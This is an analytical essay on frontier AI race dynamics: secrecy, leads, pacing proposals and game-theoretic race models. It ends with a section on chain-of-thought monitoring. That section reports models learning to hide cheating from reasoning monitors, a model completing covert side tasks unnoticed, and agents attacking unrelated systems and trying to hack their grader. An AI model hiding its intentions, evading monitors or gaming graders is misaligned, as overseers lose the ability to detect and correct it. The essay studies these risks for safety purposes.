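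Suppose the leader finishes everything except the control work on 1 January, and the control work takes until 1 July. If its lead is three months, the nearest rival reaches the same point on 1 April. A rival that also does the control work finishes in October, after the leader, but a rival that skips it can launch an uncontrolled system in April. If the lead is nine months, the rival doesn't reach that point until October, when the leader has already finished. Three extra months from secrecy would therefore be just enough for a leader that is three months ahead, while a leader that is nine months ahead doesn't need them.

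Nobody knows how long the control work will take. Suppose it has an even chance of being finished within any six months, however long it has already lasted. The chance of finishing within a lead of *L* months is then 1 − 2^(−*L*/6), which is 29 per cent for three months and 65 per cent for nine. Three more months would raise these figures to 50 and 75 per cent, a gain of 21 percentage points for the short lead and 10 for the long one. These gains depend on the leader pausing. If there is a one-in-four chance that it would, the expected gain for the short lead falls to about 5 points.

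A lead also lets a developer accept a system that is safe but less effective. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The handicap might last only until researchers find better control methods or the leader arranges an international agreement against launching unsafe systems. If the handicap is treated as a loss of effective compute, and effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a three-month lead roughly makes up for a 2.2-fold handicap and a nine-month lead for an 11-fold one. A hundredfold handicap would require a lead of more than 17 months.

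### What leading developers have done

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It said it spent about six months of that time making the model safer, the same length as the pause in Bostrom's example. But much of that work also made GPT-4 a better product, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime, so it's unclear how much of its lead the company gave up.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that it supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. The newspaper Dawn quotes the company as saying that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is". Anthropic evidently didn't think any company, including itself, had a long enough lead to pause and stay in front.

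On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to slow the improvement of their models, without halting training, so that safety work and outside checks could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei argued that spending an extra year or two on aligning models before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

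Most of this plan depends on other companies and on governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which Amodei said would require government support. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, which raises the problem of verifying their compliance.

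Others in the industry agreed with the aim. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that over 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government and that Altman supported a voluntary slowdown. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. At the end of September, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House that commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on the speed of development.

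The clearest case of a developer delaying its own work came in November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) says the delay is at least six weeks. Six weeks is about a quarter of the pause in Bostrom's example, and a company that delays pretraining can still improve its existing models by reinforcement learning. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 earlier in November, two months after Amodei's call to slow down.

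Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. According to Parekh, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. So the delay Anthropic accepts on its own is only about a sixth to a quarter of what it would accept if its competitors had to wait too. The difference roughly indicates how much competition limits a leader that wants to be careful.

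In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. This is the company's own account, but the November delay gives it some support. However, Anthropic and its main American rivals have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. The record suggests that a leader will use weeks of its lead for safety, and perhaps some months if the work also improves the product, as with GPT-4, but no leader has knowingly let a rival overtake it.

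Weeks or months may also be far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is much longer than the US lead over China. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If Amodei's estimate of a year or two is right, three months gained by secrecy would be an eighth to a quarter of the time needed. If Lifland is right, those months would hardly matter unless they helped bring about an agreement.

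It is also hard to hold a company to a promise of pacing. Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice. A developer that withholds a method to gain time could avoid this problem by stating beforehand what safety work it will do with that time and letting an outsider check whether the work was done.

### How AI research could widen a lead

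A lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI does most of the research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from an AI Futures Project scenario. Capability rises from 0 to 1 over the period, and by the end the same compute produces research ten times as fast.

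Progress therefore accelerates sharply. The leader takes about 15 months to get halfway and only 3 months to cover the rest, so a constant lead in months becomes a much larger gap in capability. By Gan's formula, a follower on the same path three months behind sets out when the leader has reached only 0.04, but is still at about 0.5 when the leader reaches 1. A follower nine months behind would then be at 0.18.

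This makes a late pause both more useful and harder to accept. Gan places three quarters of the danger in the second half of the scale, so extra safety work would help most there. But a leader three months ahead that paused for three months at the halfway point would lose all of its advantage just before the stage in which that advantage would have grown fastest. A method that speeds up automated research could also lengthen the lead in months.

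These numbers are based on an assumed path and are not a forecast. They also depend on the assumption that followers can't use the leader's models. Followers who can buy access to those models, or distil them, can speed up their own research too, and the gap will grow less.

### How people behave when they fall behind

A longer lead may also change how the followers behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

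The player in front at the end won 100 points, compared with at most 2.4 for a single round. But the winner could lose everything. The probability of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had played it in every round.

The experiment didn't confirm the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. People played Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 60 per cent as with 90 per cent, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

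In that analysis, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. In a roughly level race, the odds that a player who had just played Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe rather than Safe (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). The player's position in the race mattered less. When both had just played Safe, each step ahead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by 26 per cent (−0.296, *p* = 0.048), so each step behind raised them by 34 per cent.

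The effect of position is fragile. It was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the effect reversed, and each step ahead raised the odds of playing Unsafe again by about 19 per cent. Winners also played Unsafe more often than losers, though this is partly because Unsafe moves are faster.

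The analysis also does not show that falling behind causes recklessness, because leads were not randomly assigned. The game's rules may also exaggerate the effect. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, so a player who was behind and expected to lose could play Unsafe at little risk, whereas a real catastrophe could harm the losers too. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game and found that models differed in how they responded to their position in the race.

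Even if the effect is real, whether a longer lead reduces the risk depends on which developer's system could cause a catastrophe. Suppose two developers each have a 50 per cent chance of cutting corners, and secrecy moves the leader one step further ahead. By the estimates above, the leader's chance of cutting corners falls to 43 per cent and the follower's rises to 57 per cent. This reduces the risk if only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If either system can, secrecy does not reduce it, because the chance that at least one developer cuts corners is still about 75 per cent.

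### Prizes and the number of competitors

Gan's model also shows how much one careful developer can achieve while others keep racing. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory. Each one therefore gets the full benefit of its speed but counts only part of the danger.

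A competing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard, roughly the total danger over the period, by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, *κ* measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three laboratories, *r* = 0.25 per cent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 per cent. If a common rule set one speed for all three to maximise their joint value, the threshold would be only *r*, or 0.25 per cent.

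| | Compute spent on capability research | Months to the end of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

If only one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, achieving 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would bring. So even a leader that uses its whole lead for safety may leave most of the danger in place, if the danger can come from any laboratory.

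The table also supports withholding a method that would bring another competitor to the frontier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. As Gan summarises it, dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more competitors shifts those resources towards speed. In Gan's model, each new laboratory instead brings its own compute. If each also adds its own risk, individual laboratories may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

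However, Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger that its research added. Bostrom also expects openness to make developers equal, but thinks that equal developers will race harder. They disagree because they assume different degrees of openness. Gan's result requires every laboratory to publish everything immediately, and Gan notes that delays, private research or foreign rivals would bring back the reason to race. A developer that publishes one method while its competitors keep theirs secret is much closer to the race that Bostrom fears.

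The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and aren't estimates of real risk. Gan took the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project's scenario and chose *κ* so that three racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research. If the assumed risk is 25 per cent instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent. The comparison between one laboratory's restraint and a common rule is more useful than any single figure, but Gan treats the laboratories as equals and so doesn't model one that is already ahead.

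### The danger that a small group captures the future

A lead long enough for a safe pause may also be long enough for one company to gain power over everyone else. Bostrom counts this as a point in favour of openness, since closer competition makes one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, saying that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

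Secret methods could concentrate power differently from large stocks of chips. Compute is spread fairly widely, money can buy it, and governments have some control over it, so if everyone has the same methods, influence over AI will roughly follow existing wealth and political power. Bostrom thinks a single company is more likely to make a decisive discovery than to own most of the world's compute, so secrecy gives more influence to whichever company makes that discovery. However, if chips are plentiful and only one final idea is missing, openness would let a small group supply it and take the lead.

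Bostrom doesn't conclude that power should be spread as widely as possible. If advanced technology makes attack much easier than defence, many independent powers might be unable to stop one of them from releasing, for example, a destructive engineered organism. AIs built from the same published code may also share the same flaw, which weakens some people's hope that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom points out that competition among Homo sapiens did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

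Delay can also harm people alive today, almost 1 per cent of whom die each year. Bostrom notes that even a small change in when advanced AI arrives matters a great deal to someone who gives these people priority and expects AI to save many lives. Those who give equal weight to future generations have more reason to accept a delay that lowers the risk of extinction.

A company that hopes to use its lead for safety also has a conflict of interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the company winning the race decide how fast it should go. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Embedded evaluators could report whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, but their role, as Amodei describes it, doesn't include limiting how the company uses the power a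 long lead would give it.

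## How uncertainty about rivals' progress affects the race

A lead changes how rivals behave only if they know about it. A company that is secretly nine months ahead may face a competitor that thinks the two are level and cuts corners to overtake it. Withholding a training method can change both the lead and what rivals believe about it, and the two changes can have opposite effects on the risk.

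### Hiding a method and hiding progress

A developer can keep its methods secret while showing how capable its models are, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 when they published their loss curves. It could also do the reverse and publish a method it has tested on small models, without mentioning that it is now using the method to train a large one. DeepMind hid both its methods and its model's capabilities when it held back the Gopher paper for nine months.

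Formal models of secrecy in AI races compare races in which competitors know each other's capabilities, or notice when a rival stops, with races in which they don't. These models are about hiding progress, so their results apply to a withheld method only if publishing it would also reveal how far its owner has got. This is most likely for a method that works only in large training runs, because a convincing paper would have to report such a run. A paper that tested text filtering on small models would reveal much less.

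### Why a visible lead allows more safety

Armstrong and colleagues model a race won by the team with the highest value of capability minus safety level *s*. The winner's system avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety below *s* − Δ, so it can expect at most about *s* − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore undercuts the leader when

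*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can afford a safety of at most Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. It has no reason to choose less, because it is already winning and would only make a disaster more likely.

If the lead is 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader tried a safety of 0.6, the follower could win with a safety just under 0.4. It would then expect a payoff of just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. When the leader's safety is 0.4, the follower expects about 0.2 either way, so it gains nothing by undercutting. With *e* = 1, the follower gets no benefit from the leader's success and undercuts whenever it can. The leader can then set its safety no higher than 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

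Unlike Bostrom's argument for a long lead, which needs a leader that is willing to pause, this one works even if the leader is no more careful than its rival. Both teams want the same things, and a longer lead lets the one in front take more precautions with less risk of losing. If publishing a method cut the lead, Δ, from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of disaster at an enmity, *e*, of 0.5 would rise from 60 to 80 per cent. Halving *e* has the same effect as doubling Δ. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that companies could lower enmity by pledging to give away a share of any enormous profits, because losing the race would then matter less.

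### What competitors know about one another

The follower in this example knows exactly how far behind it is. Armstrong and colleagues also consider races in which each team knows only its own capability, and races in which teams don't know even their own. With one rival, a team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams are more careful because they are more likely to win anyway.

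The table applies their formulas to two teams. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, so a higher *μ* means capability matters more in the race and cutting corners matters less.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
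| *e* = 1, *μ* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More information usually raises the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes large risks only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/*μ*² as *μ* grows. When both capabilities are public, the winner takes large risks if the teams are close in capability, and the chance of that falls more slowly, as 1/*μ*. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge only when enmity and *μ* are both low, as in the fourth row.

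In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers knew almost nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies that can forecast a model's loss before training it are much less ignorant. The useful comparison now is between companies that know only their own capabilities and companies that also know their rivals'.

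### Close and distant rivals

Learning a rival's capability can make a team more or less careful. Suppose *e* = 1 and the leader's capability is 1. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both then learn that the follower's capability is 0.8, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead. If they instead learn that the follower's capability is 0.2, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8.

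Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, work out which effect is stronger on average. They drop the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model of two states, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that performs better by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20.

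When *m* is low, even closely matched states gain little by reducing safety. Given their payoffs, two equally capable states that know they are equal will each choose a safety of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.9, they choose full safety when *m* is below about 2.2, but only 0.37 when *m* is 6 and 0.11 when *m* is 20.

Revealing capabilities therefore lowers the overall risk in less decisive races, where it reduces the danger between distant rivals and adds little between close ones. In highly decisive races, the added danger between close rivals can outweigh this benefit. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plotted example, with *e* = 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition once *m* exceeds about 6. Even then, the difference isn't always large. As *m* grows without limit, their model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give a 49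 per cent chance of disaster under either condition for these values of *e* and *μ*.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in early research, when effort has uncertain results, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. Frontier AI in 2026 looks more like the second case, since developers can predict much of what a larger training run will achieve. The leading American companies' public models are also very close in capability. Both facts suggest that telling these companies more precisely where they stand could make them less careful. The same information might reduce the pressure to cut corners for developers six or eight months behind, but a developer that publishes its capabilities can't choose who reads about them.

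The risk is higher under all three information conditions if the loser's system can also cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, but that caution slows it just as much. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, *e* is 0.9, and both states' safety counts equally, then each chooses 45 per cent less safety than if only the winner's safety counted, unless the benefit of full safety already outweighed the lost speed.

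### Noticing that a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position.

Both firms develop a technology at full speed, and either can stop at any time but can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster may end all profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

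If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. Past that point, a firm whose rival has stopped would risk more by continuing than it would gain, so a firm that stops there can count on its rival to stop too.

If a firm notices its rival's stop only after a random delay, the firm that stopped falls behind in the meantime and still faces the danger from its rival's work. When the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes self-enforcing because neither firm gains by stopping alone, so both continue until the disaster happens. The firms might still stop together, but this isn't guaranteed.

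In one version of the model, this trap exists when firms notice a stop at a rate below

*rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*).

In this model, *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits, *λ* is the rate of disaster, *α* is the growth in a firm's profit from its own progress, and *β* is the loss from its rival's progress. Fudenberg and Koh use *r* = 0.1, *λ* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25, which gives a threshold of 1/15. If these are yearly rates, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years to trap the firms. Even with a disaster rate just above *α*, it would have to exceed five years. So on these numbers, hiding a stop for a few months wouldn't trap two firms that trust each other to act rationally.

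Without that trust, the speed of detection matters much more. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, for example because it doesn't believe in the danger. The firms now have two ways to avoid the disaster.

Two rival firms can agree to stop racing on a set date, but each is then tempted to continue until it confirms that the other has stopped. If that news arrives slowly, waiting for it is dangerous because the race continues in the meantime. If it arrives quickly, waiting is less dangerous, and the agreement breaks down. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows. Fast news makes this more attractive, because a rational rival will soon notice and stop too.

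Better detection can therefore increase the danger before reducing it. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. With rates again measured per year, the firms can still stop together if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster, because news arrives fast enough that each firm prefers to wait for confirmation but too slowly to make stopping first worthwhile. Below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. As the delay approaches zero, the chance that two rational firms both race forever falls to at most 30 per cent.

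Firms stop despite so little trust because the parameters strongly favour stopping. In this example, stopping together is worth ten times a firm's current yearly profit, while racing forever is worth only 1.2 times. Other numbers would change the delays, but the warning about partial transparency is useful. Occasional reports might encourage companies to wait for proof of each other's restraint without giving any of them enough confidence to stop first.

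### Hidden capabilities and pacing

Firms can also slow down without stopping, and speed up again later. In the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, and a disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Firms that pace their work match that speed and avoid the danger altogether.

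Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), two level firms that are exactly keeping pace with safety research won't continue to, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable, and always racing is no longer a best response to a rival that always races. Between these cutoffs, either pacing or racing can sustain itself. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances faster, at *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing is then easier to sustain because a firm gains less by racing instead.

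Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's newest model stays hidden for a fixed time before the firm releases it. The model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after release. A firm that races secretly therefore gains a head start before its rival can respond. As a result, in the middle range of hazards, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

Their formula shows how much progress can be hidden before pacing fails. I use the same values as above, with *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard whenever technology is ahead of safety research.

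An informal understanding to pace development can withstand less hidden progress when racing seems less dangerous. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing lasts only if a secret head start would raise the cheating firm's profit by no more than 9 per cent before the rival's response takes effect. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing can last even if the head start would raise that profit by 84 per cent.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, and suggest doing so through embedded evaluators such as METR. Their analysis leaves out the use of unreleased models for research. Using them this way would make secret racing more attractive, because the hidden model would help build the next one. But some of the danger would then arise before release, which gives the firm a reason to hold back.

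### Why the models disagree

Better information about rivals usually raises the danger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but it often makes restraint possible in those of Fudenberg and Koh. The main reason is that Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its level of safety only once. Knowing a rival's capability then helps a team judge how much safety it must give up, but no team can make its caution conditional on the other's. When firms act repeatedly, each can restrain itself on condition that its rival does too, but only if it knows what the rival is doing.

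Emery-Xu and colleagues study what happens when states learn each other's capabilities, whereas *Racing to Ruin* is about learning that a rival has stopped. A company could announce a pause and let an outsider confirm it without revealing how capable its best model is.

Both kinds of result can be true of the same two companies. Knowing that they are nearly level may lead them to cut corners if they have no prospect of an agreement, but they need to see each other's progress if they are trying to slow down together. Several leading developers now say they would pause only if competitors did, which can't work unless they can tell whether competitors have paused. The leading American companies can already see from released models that they are close, so much of the harm from knowing it has probably happened. For them, the case for revealing progress looks stronger than the case for hiding it,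 provided they are serious about slowing down.

### The gap between internal and public models

Companies see each other's progress late. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic included a chart of the company's released and internal models, with each internal model dated by when most employees could use it. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, calculates from this chart that between late February and late September the best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of the best public one on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If that version's scale matches the original, on which the frontier rises about 14 points a year, the gap equals roughly four months of progress, or less if Anthropic was improving faster than that.

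The gap may be growing. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in August that it was, and that Anthropic had finished training a model called Metis in February without releasing it. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, a short Chinese report of his remarks, gives political pressure as a cause. This is one analyst's account, but later reporting also describes reluctance to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. According to Parekh's summary of the article, many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most capable models. The debate covers whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train them at all.

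An unreleased model can be a large advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that the Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He said it had raised productivity so much that the team brought some plans forward by six months. This is a manager's impression rather than a measurement, but hidden head starts like the one he describes make pacing hard to sustain.

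Brinton argues that the gap intensifies the race and proposes that laboratories use only publicly released models for their own research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar proposal in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). He supports Amodei's idea of a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor, but would require the developer to make the model publicly available for at least 90 days first.

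Either rule would let rivals see a model before its owner could use it to pull further ahead. But rivals could also distil the model, and users could try to misuse it. If the employees in Mills's article are right, some models are too dangerous to release for this purpose. A developer can give rivals much of the same information by letting an evaluator publish an unreleased model's scores, as METR's chart did after a delay.

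### How rivals misjudge each other

Competitors that can't see each other's progress have to guess, and they have guessed wrong in both directions. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961 the US, which had 40, learned that the Soviets had four. The US kept building and had produced more than 1,000 by 1965.

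Before the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, the US had made the opposite mistake. President Eisenhower's government underestimated Soviet progress, so he gave the American satellite programme low priority. When the launch showed that the two countries were close, he reversed course, and the US put up its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear programme, assembled a weapon in 1979 and didn't set off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases after the fact to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. The missile race does show that boasting about progress nobody can check may be worse than either saying nothing or proving the claim.

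In AI, the available evidence probably makes the race look closer than it is. Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four months relies mostly on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, though some of these aren't fully private. A leading company that relied on the public figure would think its rivals were about twice as close as the private tests suggest. In the two-team race, a leader that underestimates its lead by half chooses half as much safety as it would if it knew the true size.

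The gap between internal and public models has a similar effect on followers. A Chinese developer that compares its best model with Anthropic's released ones may underestimate its lag by about four months, unless its own unreleased models are equally far ahead of its public ones. Rivals may also draw conclusions from silence, as a Soviet physicist did when American papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing.

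A developer that withholds a method can correct such mistakes by publishing its models' capabilities. But rivals that see what a model can do may start looking for the method sooner, as with GPT-3. An overall score gives them fewer clues than a demonstration of a new ability, so a developer that wants to keep a method secret and still let others judge its progress would do better to publish the score.

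## What withholding costs safety research

The last premise of the safety argument is that the harm done by withholding training methods is smaller than the risk it removes. Much of that harm falls on outside researchers who look for flaws in AI models. They can test a finished model as often as they like, but the answers to some of their questions depend on how the developer trained it. Published scores measure how capable the model is and don't explain how it came to behave as it does.

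### Whether training rewarded the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can have a second model read these steps for signs of cheating or sabotage. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this one of the most effective ways to oversee current systems. After a 2026 hacking incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI said that such a monitor, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents.

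The monitor is useful only if the model writes down what it is actually doing. Suppose the program that scores the model during reinforcement learning takes its reasoning as input. If the model writes that it is about to fake a result, it gets a low score, so training makes it less likely to write that. The model may stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. An outsider who reads the finished model's reasoning may be unable to tell which happened, because an honest model and one that hides its intentions can write equally innocent text.

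Anthropic disclosed such a problem in its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had given the scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. These covered office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one test, a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length, compared with about zero for earlier models. It was also more capable than those models, so the error may not be the cause.

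In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it still refrained from training on the model's chain of thought. Despite this policy, an unnoticed bug could have caused such training.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique on LessWrong, describes two other lapses, one involving Opus 4 and a much smaller one involving Opus 4.6. Commenters add that scoring code also received the reasoning in 7.8 per cent of episodes for Opus 4.7, and in far fewer for Opus 4.8. According to the critique, anyone who read 100 random examples of what the scoring code received would probably have found the main error. If 8 per cent of examples are faulty, a sample of 100 has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one, but only Anthropic could have done this easy check.

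One commenter argued that the error had no effect, because a model's reasoning is irrelevant to whether it has completed an office task. Another replied that if a model did the scoring, it would probably give a lower score to reasoning that stated an intention to cheat. Nobody can settle this without seeing the scoring instructions.

OpenAI later reported a similar mistake. Redwood Research, a safety research group that saw a draft of OpenAI's report, wrote in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) that graders could see the reasoning in 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. OpenAI found that this had no easily measured effect on the scores and that its measure of how well monitors can read the model stayed fairly constant. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra concern the mistake had caused.

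The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts and received a lower score only for those. They would be 15 in every million of all attempts, too few to change an average, but training might still teach the model to stop mentioning the wish. If the whole run used ten trillion tokens, which the reviewer considers possible, those attempts would contain about 150 million tokens. The reviewer gives a rough 3 per cent chance that training suppressed such statements. A better estimate would require knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI used, which the company left out as commercially sensitive.

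Reasoning can also become misleading when no grader sees it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of Britain's AI Security Institute, told models about loopholes in a coding task and asked them not to use them. The models learned to use them anyway. The model's reasoning matched what it did in a run without a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting behaviour, but not in a run with one. Two runs can't establish a rule, but they suggest that one training setting may determine whether monitoring a model's reasoning works.

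*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that, in toy tasks, a model penalised during training for mentioning a form of cheating in its answer also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. The researchers suspect, but haven't shown, that this happens in realistic training. If it does, a model's reasoning could be unreliable even if its developer truthfully says it never scored that reasoning during training.

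### Whether the model had seen the tests

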